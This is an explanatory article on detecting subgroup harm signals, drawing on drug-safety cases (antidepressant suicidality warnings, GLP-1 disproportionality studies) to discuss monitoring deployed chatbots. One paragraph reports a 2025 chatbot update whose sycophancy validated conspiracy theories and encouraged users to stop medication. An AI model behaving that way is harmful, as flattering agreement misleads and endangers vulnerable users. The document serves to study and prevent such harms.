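# Subgroup harm signals and warning labels for deployed AI models

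## What a subgroup harm signal is

A subgroup harm signal is evidence that a product may be harming a particular group of users who share some feature, such as age, sex, a diagnosis or a pattern of use. The evidence is strong enough to justify an investigation but does not prove that the product caused the harm. Drug regulators have looked for such signals for decades, because a medicine that suits most patients can injure a few. Developers of AI chatbots now face a similar task, and many of the methods researchers propose for them come from medicine.

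### How an average can hide a harm

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10,000 are vulnerable, for instance because they are prone to psychosis. In an ordinary month, 2% of the vulnerable users and 0.10% of everyone else suffer a bad outcome, such as a mental health crisis. The developer then releases an update that doubles the rate among vulnerable users and slightly lowers it for everyone else.

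| | Users | Cases before | Cases after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) | +200 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 990 (0.10%) | 792 (0.08%) | −198 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1,190 (0.1190%) | 1,192 (0.1192%) | +2 |

A developer who watches only the total sees two extra cases. Nobody would notice them, because chance alone typically moves the monthly total by about 35 in either direction. Among the 10,000 vulnerable users, chance moves the count by about 14, so a rise of 200 is unmistakable. To see that rise, the developer has to be able to tell who belongs to the subgroup.

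The example is contrived in one respect, which is that the gains almost exactly cancel the harm. Without the gains, the total would rise by 17%, to 1,390. A developer would probably notice that, but could easily attribute it to heavier use or the time of year.

### Why trials before release miss it

The trials that medicines go through before approval are poor at finding harms of this kind. In *FDA's Role in Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance*, Kim, a safety evaluator at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists the reasons: the trials are short and relatively small, take a narrow range of patients, and do not record adverse events well enough.

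Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2011 and 2023. The median was 1,787, excluding medicines for rare diseases. A random sample of that size from the million chatbot users above would contain about 18 vulnerable people. The developer should expect 0.4 bad outcomes among them in a month before the update and 0.7 in a month after it, a difference no analysis could detect. Across all 498 medicines, the median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017.

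Follow-up is also short. Under a 1994 international guideline, at least 300 people should take a long-term medicine for six months before approval, and at least 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues examined 154 such medicines, again excluding those for rare diseases, and could confirm that 83 met the six-month standard. For another 57, the approval documents gave no six-month figure. Even a medicine that meets the standard may cause a harm that takes two years to appear.

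Excluding vulnerable people from trials matters most for psychiatric harm. *The generalizability of psychotherapy efficacy trials in major depressive disorder* cites findings that only 12–34% of people in routine outpatient treatment for depression would have qualified for an antidepressant trial. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* notes that trials usually exclude anyone who is acutely suicidal. The practice may be spreading in research on children. According to *How Many Anxious Kids in Community Mental Health Would Be Eligible*, 7 of 22 trials for anxious children published in 2000–2009 excluded those with suicidal thoughts, compared with 6 of 7 in 2020–2024, though the second sample is very small. Such rules have sound ethical and methodological reasons, but they mean that the safety results describe the patients who were least likely to come to harm.

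Problems therefore surface late. Kim reports that of 222 novel medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% later had a significant safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety notice. Psychiatric medicines were among those with higher rates.

### Spontaneous reports and the databases that hold them

After approval, regulators lean heavily on spontaneous reports. A spontaneous report is an account of suspected harm that a user, relative, professional or company sends in without any study asking for it. Three collections come up repeatedly in the drug cases:

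- The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) holds US reports on medicines. On March 11, 2026 the FDA moved its data into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, as FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* records, but most research still uses the old name.
- The Yellow Card scheme belongs to the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Patients can report as well as professionals, and MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* tells them that a suspicion is enough. The agency particularly wants reports about children. For new medicines under additional monitoring, which carry a black triangle, it wants every suspected reaction, however mild.
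- VigiBase is the global database of the World Health Organization (WHO). It dates from 1968 and takes reports from over 160 countries, according to *VigiBase (2026)*.

At the end of 2025, VigiBase held 42.4 million reports and FAERS held 26.3 million, though more than half of the FAERS reports are also in VigiBase (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026, *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*).

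Reports vary in quality. Kim contrasts two about the same imaginary drug. In the first, the reporter wrote only that a man's blood platelets fell on an unknown date. In the second, a 60-year-old had normal platelets on the day of the first dose, a dangerously low count 14 days later and a normal count again five days after stopping. Only the second lets a reviewer check the timing and consider other explanations. Incomplete reports make harm to subgroups especially hard to detect. Excluding COVID-19 vaccines, Panajotovikj and Mestres found that only 60% of FAERS reports included an age and only 54% a sex, which makes it hard to spot a harm confined to, say, teenage boys.

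Most harm never reaches a database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions (2006)*, a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. The median was still 85% for particular serious reactions to particular drugs. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier evidence that health professionals' knowledge and attitudes are strongly related to under-reporting. Many patients do not know that they can report reactions, or find the system confusing, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*.

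In the chatbot example, a 94% loss would leave about 12 reports a month from vulnerable users before the update and 24 after it, among roughly 70 in all. Multiplying these figures back up does not give the true number, because the reported share does not stay constant. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study, warns that under-reporting may differ by age group and that media attention can change it. Publicity and lawsuits can both raise the number of reports without any rise in harm, which is called stimulated reporting.

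### A signal, a rate and a cause

The 24 reports in the example could amount to a signal. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) uses the word for information about an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that needs further investigation. According to EMA's *Signal management*, the patient's illness or another medicine could instead be responsible. Kim also counts a newly identified at-risk population as a signal, even if the harm itself is already known, and this is the kind of signal discussed here.

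A rate is the number of cases divided by the number of people who could have become cases, over a stated period. The denominator is the reference population, which is everyone exposed to the product, broken down by subgroup. Reports do not supply it, so the German researchers had to use surveys and data on reimbursed prescriptions. The prescription data covered about 90% of the population and left out hospital treatment. Where no denominator exists, analysts often use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether an event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. This can point to a signal but cannot give a rate, and *Causal Inference Tools for Pharmacovigilance (2025)* cautions that biases in the reports often pull the result away from the true causal effect.

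Saying that an update caused harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it. Even a perfectly measured rate of 4% among vulnerable users does not settle whether the update produced the extra cases, since something else may have changed in the same month. The hardest problem is confounding by indication, which occurs when the condition that leads people to use a product also causes the harm under study. Depression leads people to take antidepressants and also causes suicidal thoughts, so antidepressant users will have more such thoughts than other people even if the drugs are harmless. De (2018), in *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, says that FAERS is less useful for events that could be symptoms of the treated disease and for events that are common anyway; suicidal thoughts in people with depression fit both descriptions.

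### From signal to action

Regulators move from suspicion to decision in stages. EMA names six: detection, validation, confirmation, analysis and prioritisation, assessment, and a recommendation for action. The early stages weed out signals with too little behind them. Assessment takes up the question of cause, and Kim lists what FDA reviewers look for:

- whether the event followed the exposure
- whether it stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and returned on restarting
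- whether larger doses brought more of it
- whether related drugs show the same pattern
- whether a biological mechanism is plausible
- whether the reviewers can rule out other explanations

Every quarter, the FDA publishes a list of potential signals it is still evaluating. It stresses that listing a drug does not mean it has found that the drug carries the risk. Some evaluations end with no action, and others lead to more data collection, a label change, a programme to manage the risk, or suspension or withdrawal of the product.

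A boxed warning, or black box warning, is the most prominent warning the FDA puts on a drug label. The FDA ordered one for antidepressants in 2004 because of suicidality in young people. Suicidality means suicidal thoughts or behaviour, as trials count them, and is not the same as death by suicide.

An action has its own effects, which someone then has to measure. A common method is the interrupted time series, a study design that compares an outcome after an event with the trend before it. Researchers who use it to study a warning are partly looking for backfire, which happens when a warning or restriction increases the harm it was meant to reduce or causes a larger one.

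### What changes when the product is a chatbot

Reporting systems of this kind barely exist for AI. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose one and say they know of no public equivalent in mainstream use. The Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about AI, but NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2026) lists AI under medical devices, and a general-purpose chatbot is not sold as one. AI models also differ from medical products in several ways that affect monitoring, so copying the medical system would not be enough.

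People use chatbots without a prescriber. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows the patient's age and diagnosis, records what the drug is for, and may see the patient again. Nobody records why someone uses a chatbot, and the same product can be a coding tool for one person and an AI companion for another. An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its developer built it for that. Confounding by indication applies fully to chatbots too, since loneliness or the start of a delusion may be why someone starts using one.

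AI models also have no fixed dose. One person may send three messages a week while another talks through the night. Hours of use are a crude substitute for a dose in milligrams, because two conversations of the same length can differ completely in content. This weakens one of the reviewers' better tests of cause, which is to check whether more exposure brings more harm.

The product also changes while people are using it. In April 2025 OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The fault was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A report that omits the date or the model version may be impossible to tie to a change like this. Dai and colleagues also doubt that social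 media would catch a less visible fault. Sycophancy appeared to affect every kind of user and led to funny or alarming posts. Some faults affect only a small share of users, as in the worked example, where 99% had no reason to complain, and posts about them never spread.

A developer can count its accounts exactly but usually cannot say how many belong to 15-year-olds or to people with bipolar disorder, which is almost the reverse of what drug regulators know. Users can misstate their age, and a person in a first psychotic episode may have no diagnosis to disclose. The developer therefore usually lacks the breakdown of the reference population that would expose a subgroup harm.

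A chatbot developer does have one large advantage over a drug company, which is that it can keep the conversations themselves, with times and model versions, and search them without waiting for anyone to file a report. A drug company can't look up every dose a patient took and what happened in the hours around it. Anthropic already has a tool, Clio, that groups conversations into clusters to reveal unexpected kinds of use. A developer could also give an update to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves. This would deal with confounding directly, provided the developer could identify the vulnerable users in each half.

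However, the record covers only what people typed, not what happened to them, so a hospital admission or a death appears only if someone mentions it. The record is also private, whereas drug companies must by law pass reports of harm to the FDA, and about 95% of the reports in FAERS arrive that way. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues say that AI regulators have significantly less information than developers, and recommend mandatory reporting that starts with a narrow class of severe events. Without usage data, outsiders can collect accounts of harm but cannot work out how common it is.

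## How the suicide risk of antidepressants in young people was found

Doctors suspected for decades that antidepressants could make some patients suicidal, but nobody demonstrated it until 2004, when the FDA pooled 24 trials in children and adolescents. The suspicion became a public controversy in 1990 over fluoxetine, which Eli Lilly sold as Prozac. Fluoxetine is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), one of a class of antidepressants that doctors were then beginning to prescribe widely.

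### Six patients on fluoxetine

Teicher, Glod and Cole (1990), in *Emergence of Intense Suicidal Preoccupation During Fluoxetine Treatment*, described six depressed patients, aged 19 to 62, who developed violent suicidal thoughts an average of 26 days after starting fluoxetine. One, a 39-year-old man who had never had suicidal thoughts, began to fantasise about killing himself in a gas explosion or a car crash. His mother and former wife both telephoned his clinicians in alarm. After stopping the drug, most of the patients took about three months to be completely free of the thoughts.

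The three clinicians acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. The patients had complicated illnesses, and four were also taking other drugs. The clinicians doubted that the depression had simply got worse, partly because all six patients had been depressed before without becoming so violently suicidal. They concluded only that fluoxetine might induce suicidal thoughts in some people. From their own practice, they estimated the frequency at 3.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.3% to 7.5%.

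Lilly reviewed its trials and the FDA reviewed its spontaneous reports, and both presented their findings to an FDA advisory committee in September 1991. *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)* (Laughren, 2006) describes the meeting. Relatives of people who had killed themselves testified for hours. The FDA had a very large number of reports of suicidality on Prozac, but its staff showed that reporting followed the 1990 paper and other publicity, so the publicity could plausibly have prompted the reports. Lilly's pooled trials showed no increase in suicidality. Most of the committee saw no clear evidence of a risk in adults, and the label did not change.

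### Why case reports could not settle it

The obstacle was confounding by indication: depression itself causes suicidality, as the standard label already acknowledged.

The later trials show how hard the risk was to detect. Over a few months, about 2% of young patients on placebo became suicidal, compared with about 4% of those on a drug. A doctor who gave the drug to 100 young patients and reported every case would file about four reports. About two of those four patients would have become suicidal anyway, and nothing in the reports would show which two.

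Healy (2000) thought the case reports were more informative than this. Several groups had published further cases after 1990, and they broadly agreed on how soon the problem began and found it more likely at higher doses. FDA reviewers look for both patterns, among other things, when they assess cause. But doctors raise the dose when a patient is not improving. The 19-year-old in the 1990 series went from 20 to 80 mg a day while her condition deteriorated, so her deterioration may have been part of the reason for her high dose.

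Studies that followed larger groups of patients were still hard to interpret. In *Prospective Study of Fluoxetine Treatment and Suicidal Behavior in Affectively Ill Subjects*, patients who took fluoxetine were more severely ill beforehand than those who did not. They still showed somewhat less suicidal behaviour, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The debate also focused on the wrong age group. The committee's conclusion concerned adults, and five of the six patients in the 1990 paper were 30 or older. Later trials found no overall increase in suicidality at those ages.

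### The paroxetine trials and the unpublished evidence

Randomised trials in children made it possible to separate the drugs' effect on suicide risk from the effect of depression itself. Because chance decides who gets the drug, the two groups should be about equally depressed at the start, which removes confounding by indication. US law gave companies six more months of patent protection for running such trials, but did not require them to publish the results. *Duty to Warn* (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020) says that many trials in depressed young people stayed unpublished, probably because the drugs had not worked. Doctors who relied on journals therefore saw a selection of trials that made the drugs look better than the full set would have.

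In 2003 regulators examined paediatric trials of paroxetine, an SSRI that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Paxil in the United States, and found that possibly suicide-related events were more common on the drug in one of three trials. According to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Deliberates Suicidality in Children on Antidepressants*, the MHRA, the UK drug regulator, acted in June and then changed the label to say that paroxetine should not be used for depression in children. On June 19 the FDA recommended that doctors not use it for major depression in children and adolescents. In a GlaxoSmithKline analysis cited by Spielmans and colleagues, reviewers who did not know which treatment each patient had received found suicide-related events in 3.4% of young patients on paroxetine and 0.9% of those on placebo.

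The FDA asked the makers of other antidepressants to search their own paediatric trials. The maker of venlafaxine found a signal and wrote to doctors in August 2003, and the MHRA ruled out that drug for children too. In October, a second FDA advisory told doctors that preliminary data suggested more suicidality on antidepressants than on placebo.

### The blind reclassification

The preliminary figures were seriously flawed because the companies had classified the events themselves (FDA, *Meeting Notice*, 2004) and had done so inconsistently. One company might count a cut wrist as self-harm while another called it an accident. FDA advisers who met in February 2004 thought the evidence too weak for broad recommendations, according to American Medical News (2004). The FDA therefore had suicide experts at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing which patients had taken a drug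 and which a placebo.

FDA staff later used the same approach for adult trials, and Stone, Laughren and colleagues, in *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (2009), explain how it worked there:

1. Companies searched their records for text such as "overdos-", "hang" and "gas".
2. They removed false positives, such as "epigastric pain", which contains the letters "gas". FDA staff checked these.
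3. They wrote a narrative of each remaining event and took out anything that might reveal the treatment.
4. Three trained raters independently classified each event as a suicide, an attempt, preparation for an attempt, suicidal thoughts, self-injury with unclear intent, or an event with too little information to judge.

The first four of those classes counted as suicidality.

For the paediatric analysis, the FDA pooled 23 company trials with one publicly funded trial, the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study (TADS), covering over 4,400 patients in total. Patients on antidepressants had 1.95 times the risk of suicidality of those on placebo (95% interval 1.28 to 2.98). Only one of the 24 trials showed a statistically significant increase on its own, so the result depended on pooling. Laughren calls the analysis the first systematic demonstration that antidepressants could cause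 suicidality.

### What a doubled risk means

A rise from about 2% to about 4% is two extra cases for every 100 young people treated, or one for every 50. This may be an overestimate. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites a later analysis of more trials, which found 0.7 extra cases per 100, or one for every 143 treated, and one extra patient who benefited for every eight treated.

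None of the young people in the FDA's 24 trials died by suicide, but the trials could not show whether antidepressants raise or lower the number of suicides. If about 2,200 of the participants took a drug, zero deaths is consistent with a true death rate as high as 1 in 730. Most of the trials also excluded actively suicidal patients, and participants saw clinicians far more often than ordinary patients do.

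The combined measure also counts suicidal thoughts and serious attempts in the same total, and trials lasting a few months provide little evidence about a year of treatment. Suicidal thoughts are still worth counting, because they predicted later attempts among adolescents in research cited by Spielmans and colleagues.

### A split vote

Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on September 13 and 14, 2004. All 27 voting members agreed that they could not rule out an increased risk for any of the tested drugs (FDA, 2004, transcript). The committees then voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning (California Healthline, *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Black Box Warnings on Antidepressants*).

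Supporters of the strong warning thought a weaker one would go unnoticed. One panel member, Pollock, argued that drug advertising kept patients from noticing ordinary leaflets, and that a warning needs less proof than a claim that a drug works. Only fluoxetine had convincing evidence of benefit in depressed children. Another member, Newman, said in the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panels Urge Strong Warnings on Antidepressants* that it "would not be that bad" if doctors prescribed antidepressants less.

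Others feared that a boxed warning would keep patients from getting treatment. Pine, a child psychiatrist, considered fluoxetine's benefit moderate, not small, and was uneasy about a boxed warning. He recalled that use of Cylert, another drug in child psychiatry, had fallen dramatically once its safety problems became public. Griffith wondered whether doctors now automatically refused to use any drug with a boxed warning. The chair, Goodman, worried that some patients would stop treatment, relapse and become suicidal. In effect, they were predicting that the warning would backfire, and researchers still dispute whether it did.

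There was more agreement on warning about all antidepressants, including ones nobody had tested properly in children. Wang pointed out that if the FDA exempted untested drugs, companies would have a reason to run poor trials or none. Doctors might also go back to the older tricyclic antidepressants, which are more dangerous in overdose. Gibbons, a statistician, added that a single new drug would probably never have enough trial patients to reveal a risk of this size, so its maker could always say no risk had appeared.

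The members did not want to follow the UK, which had by then contraindicated nearly all the newer antidepressants except fluoxetine for depressed children. British specialists could still prescribe a contraindicated drug in some circumstances, but a contraindication on a US label means that nobody should ever use the drug for that purpose.

The FDA ordered the boxed warning in October 2004, and it appeared on labels early in 2005. It described the risk of suicidality in children and adolescents, gave the rates from the trials (4% on antidepressants and 2% on placebo), and noted that no suicides had occurred in them. It told prescribers to weigh the risk against the patient's need and to watch for worsening depression, suicidality or unusual changes in behaviour. Families were also to watch the patient closely and stay in touch with the prescriber. Pharmacists had to give patients a medication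 guide.

Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary on *Duty to Warn*, say that the warning was meant to encourage monitoring, not to discourage appropriate prescribing. But at the 2004 meeting, Fost had complained that nobody had said what monitoring meant, which could be a weekly visit or a telephone call.

### A risk that reverses with age

The committees also asked the FDA to check for the risk in adults. Eight companies supplied data on 99,231 people in 372 trials. Stone and colleagues concentrated on the 77,207 with psychiatric conditions, because suicidality was very rare among the rest. They reported odds ratios, which are almost the same as relative risks when events are this uncommon. A ratio above 1 means more suicidality on the drug than on placebo.

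| Age | Odds ratio for suicidality (95% interval) | Difference per 1,000 treated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97–2.71) | +5.3 |
| 25–34 | 0.76 (0.53–1.08) | −1.6 |
| 35–44 | 0.78 (0.53–1.14) | −1.3 |
| 45–54 | 0.94 (0.60–1.46) | −0.6 |
| 55–64 | 0.62 (0.30–1.27) | −1.9 |
| 65–74 | 0.53 (0.22–1.33) | −3.9 |
| 75 and over | 0.22 (0.06–0.79) | −12.4 |
| All ages | 0.83 (0.69–1.00) | −1.3 |

Antidepressants appear to increase suicidality in adults under 25, but this group made up fewer than one in ten participants, so someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the drugs slightly protect against it. The researchers warn against applying the overall figure to other populations, since it depends on the mix of ages in the trials. With more young participants, it would probably have shown a higher risk.

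The result for under-25s is fragile on its own, because its interval just includes 1. The evidence for a difference between age groups is stronger. The odds ratio for under-25s was about twice that for everyone older (2.05, with an interval of 1.26 to 3.34). The researchers had also planned to examine under-25s before any other age group, because of the paediatric findings, so they did not pick this group after trying many.

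For suicidal behaviour, which excludes suicidal thoughts alone, the odds ratio was 2.30 for people under 25, 1.03 for those aged 25 to 64, and 0.06 for those 65 or over. (The paper's abstract gives 0.87 for the middle group, but its results table shows that this figure covers everyone aged 25 or over.) Only eight people died by suicide across the 372 trials, too few to draw conclusions about deaths.

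Nobody has established why the effect changes with age. Stone and colleagues suggest that the drugs have two separate effects, relieving depression in some patients and provoking suicidality in others. Goodman and Storch suspect that the developing brain is more prone to side effects such as agitation and disinhibition, which can lead to suicidality if nobody notices them.

The FDA presented these results to its advisers in December 2006. The advisers agreed unanimously that labels should describe the risk to young adults, and voted 6 to 2 to change the boxed warning, according to Drug Topics' *Should antidepressants add suicide risk in young adults?* (2007). In May 2007 the FDA told manufacturers to extend the warning to people under 25. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reported that the new text also mentioned the lower risk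 in people aged 65 and over, and noted that psychiatric illnesses such as depression themselves carry a higher risk of suicide.

### Did the trials measure the right thing?

Fornaro, Anastasia and colleagues (2019), in *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults*, object that the trials were not designed to measure suicidality. This is true, but careless recording in a blinded trial usually affects both groups alike and so tends to hide a difference. To produce a false doubling, the errors would have to occur mainly among patients taking the drug. Fornaro and colleagues also argue that a relative risk makes a small danger look large. That objection applies better to news coverage than to the label, which gave the absolute risks of 4% and 2%.

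That could have happened if patients on antidepressants talked more openly, or saw doctors about side effects and mentioned suicidal thoughts while they were there. Stone and colleagues doubt it because such a bias would not easily explain why the effect varied with age, or why it was larger for suicidal acts than for thoughts. The finding of a larger effect for acts is based on only 40 people under 25 who attempted suicide or prepared to.

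Gibbons, who had sat on the 2004 panel, and colleagues later reanalysed fluoxetine trials using the suicide question on a depression rating scale instead. They found no increase in young people. Spielmans and colleagues reply that this question is not sensitive enough. In the paroxetine trials, it showed no difference between drug and placebo, even though blinded reviewers had found suicidal events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% on placebo. This mismatch alone does not prove which measure is wrong, but the reviewers had descriptions of actual events, while Gibbons and colleagues relied on one question from a general depression scale and on one drug.

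Three more recent paediatric trials used a questionnaire designed to detect suicidality and also found no increase. One of them tested escitalopram, another SSRI, and reported events in 11 of 155 patients on the drug and 9 of 157 on placebo. According to Spielmans and colleagues, two of those nine had switched to escitalopram before the event. Even with that corrected, the trial was too small to show whether the drug raises the risk. If the FDA's estimate is right, the trial should have produced only about six cases on escitalopram and three on placebo.

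TADS has a similar problem. In its first 12 weeks, 10 of 109 patients on fluoxetine had suicidal events, compared with 3 of 112 on placebo. The difference looks much smaller in a later TADS paper covering 36 weeks, which reports events in 16 patients in the fluoxetine group and 12 in the placebo group, but nine of those 12 were taking an SSRI when the event occurred.

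## Reports of suicidal thoughts on GLP-1 drugs and disproportionality analysis

GLP-1 receptor agonists are drugs that lower blood sugar and reduce appetite by mimicking a gut hormone. Novo Nordisk sells the best known, semaglutide, as Ozempic for type 2 diabetes and as Wegovy for weight loss. It also sells an older one, liraglutide, as Saxenda for weight loss. In 2023 European regulators began to investigate whether these drugs could cause suicidal thoughts. Several early studies used disproportionality analysis, and their results conflicted. Later trials and cohort studies mostly settled the question, though less so for people with serious mental illness.

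### Three reports from Iceland

The investigation began with three cases. Ring (2023), in *The hugely popular weight-loss drugs including Ozempic may cause suicidal thoughts*, reported that the Icelandic medicines agency had noted two cases of suicidal thoughts in people taking Saxenda or Ozempic, and that a third case involved thoughts of self-injury. Authorities then searched for more and found about 150 possible cases (EMA, 2023). By then, people had used semaglutide and liraglutide for more than 20 million patient-years (one patient-year is one person taking a drug for a year).

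These numbers do not show whether the drugs are dangerous. Surveys typically find that a few per cent of adults have suicidal thoughts in any year. At 3%, 20 million patient-years would include about 600,000 cases even if the drugs caused none, so the 150 reports were a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the actual cases.

There were still reasons to look further. GLP-1 receptors occur in the brain, and *GLP-1 Receptor Agonist Use and Risk of Suicide Death* (Ueda, Söderling and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research linking weight-loss surgery and other weight-loss drugs to suicide and self-harm. It also cites a theory that GLP-1 drugs protect against depression. In the United States, Wegovy and Saxenda had carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour since their approval, but FDA (2026) explains that the warning was based on experience with older weight-loss medicines. KSL's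 *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels* cites a Reuters count of 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the FDA's database between 2010 and 2023.

### Comparing shares of reports

Mukhopadhyay and Markatou (2025), in *SurVigilance*, list several methods of disproportionality analysis, all of which need counts of each event for each product. The simplest arrangement is a two-by-two table. Suppose a public database holds 2,200 reports about chatbots, of which 200 concern model A:

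| | Delusion reports | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other models | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Total | 130 | 2,070 | 2,200 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides delusions' share of model A's reports by their share of the other models' reports. These shares are 15% (30/200) and 5% (100/2,000), so the PRR is 15/5 = 3.0.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. For model A the odds are 30 delusion reports to 170 others, and for the other models they are 100 to 1,900. Dividing the first by the second gives (30 × 1,900)/(170 × 100) = 3.35. When the event is rare, the ROR and PRR are almost equal.

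The information component (IC) compares the observed count with the count to expect if delusions were equally prominent in every model's reports. Delusions make up 130 of the 2,200 reports, so model A's 200 reports should include 200 × 130/2,200 = 11.8 of them. In its common form:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5)/(expected + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5/12.3) ≈ 1.3

An IC of 0 means that the observed count matches the expected one. Each additional point means roughly a doubling.

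Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts is a simple form of shrinkage, which pulls ratios based on little data towards 1. Suppose an analyst expects 0.1 reports of an event and receives one. The raw ratio is 10, but the adjusted ratio is 1.5/0.6 = 2.5. If the analyst expects 10 reports and receives 100, the raw ratio is again 10, but the adjusted ratio is 9.6.

Empirical Bayes measures use the database itself to set how strongly to shrink the ratios. The software estimates how widely the ratios usually vary across all pairs of products and events, and uses that spread as a starting assumption about each pair. The ratio for a pair with two reports stays close to the typical value, while the ratio for a pair with 500 reports hardly changes.

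| Measure | Model A | Usual threshold for a signal |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.0 | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 |
| ROR | 3.35 (95% interval 2.17–5.19) | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1 |
| IC | 1.3 (lower end about 0.7) | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| Empirical Bayes ratio | Needs data on other events | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

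Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the conventional 5% significance level. Model A scores about 33, so it passes every test that can be run on the table. The thresholds are only conventions for deciding what to investigate.

### What the VigiBase study found

In *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality*, Schoretsanitis, Weiler and colleagues (2024) applied the ROR and IC to all 36.2 million reports in VigiBase as of August 30, 2023. Of the 30,527 reports on semaglutide, 107 described suicidal thoughts, suicidal behaviour or self-harm. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 94 of these, compared with about 65 expected if semaglutide's reports had resembled the rest of the database.

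For semaglutide, the ROR for suicidal thoughts was 1.45 (95% interval 1.18 to 1.77) and the IC was 0.53 (0.19 to 0.78), so it met the signal threshold on both measures. The same counts give a PRR of 1.44, so an analyst using the usual PRR threshold of 2 would have seen no signal. Liraglutide had 116 reports of suicidal thoughts, against about 111 expected, and showed no signal on the ROR or the IC.

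Chance is unlikely to explain the signal, and bias is more plausible. The researchers ran 15 tests of the two drugs against particular kinds of suicidal thoughts and acts. Only this one produced a signal, but its interval is far enough from 1 to survive a correction for 15 tests. Other researchers found a different pattern in the FDA's reports (FAERS). *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality*, a systematic review, describes an analysis that gave liraglutide an ROR of 3.26, while Schoretsanitis and colleagues cite another that found no association for GLP-1 drugs.

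Individual case histories did little to show whether the drug caused the suicidal thoughts. Schoretsanitis and colleagues reported that the thoughts resolved after the patient stopped the drug in 62.5% of cases, but such thoughts often come and go anyway. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* (Ueda, 2026) gives an example of how hard it is to judge cause one patient at a time. In a trial of another GLP-1 drug, albiglutide, investigators who did not know which treatment each patient had received attributed five deaths to the study drug, but three of those patients had taken a placebo.

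### How publicity and other products change the ratio

Suppose a newspaper publishes an article about model A and delusions, and 30 more users then report delusions they had months earlier. Model A now has 60 delusion reports out of 230, and its PRR rises from 3.0 to 5.2, although no new harm has occurred. This effect is called stimulated reporting. The extra reports may well be genuine, since most harm goes unreported, and discarding them would lose real cases. But the higher PRR does not mean that model A has become more dangerous, or that it is worse than a rival that journalists have ignored.

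Publicity may have affected the VigiBase result in the same way, because the data include about eight weeks of reports from after the European review began. Suicidal thoughts and acts made up 0.8% of reports on semaglutide in 2023, compared with 0.35% over the whole period. Schoretsanitis and colleagues suggest that growing use for obesity and longer clinical experience may explain the increase in reports. Repeating the analysis with only reports from before July 2023 would help separate that explanation from publicity about suicide, though semaglutide was already famous by then.

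Reports about other products can also hide a signal, which is called masking. If lawsuits added 400 delusion reports about model B to the original table, the other models would have 500 delusion reports out of 2,400, or 21%, and model A's PRR would fall from 3.0 to 0.7 even though its own reports had not changed. Many reports of other problems with the same product can also hide a signal. If 400 additional reports about model A were billing complaints, delusions would fall to 5% of its reports and its PRR would drop to 1.0. GLP-1 drugs have many reports of nausea and other stomach problems, which may dilute psychiatric signals.

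Masking probably helps explain why the choice of comparison mattered so much for semaglutide. VigiBase includes antidepressants and other psychiatric drugs, whose reports often mention suicidal thoughts. When the researchers compared semaglutide with single drugs for diabetes or obesity, its ROR was much higher:

| Semaglutide compared with | ROR for suicidal thoughts (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All other drugs | 1.45 (1.18–1.77) |
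| Metformin (diabetes) | 3.86 (2.91–5.12) |
| Orlistat (weight loss) | 4.24 (2.69–6.69) |
| Dapagliflozin (diabetes) | 5.56 (3.23–9.60) |

These comparisons also have a weakness, because none of the three drugs had nearly as much publicity as semaglutide. Comparing semaglutide with other GLP-1 drugs does not settle the matter either, because it can look worse or better depending on which drug the analyst picks. In European reports of suicidal events, *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation* found an ROR of 2.05 for semaglutide against dulaglutide but 0.51 against liraglutide.

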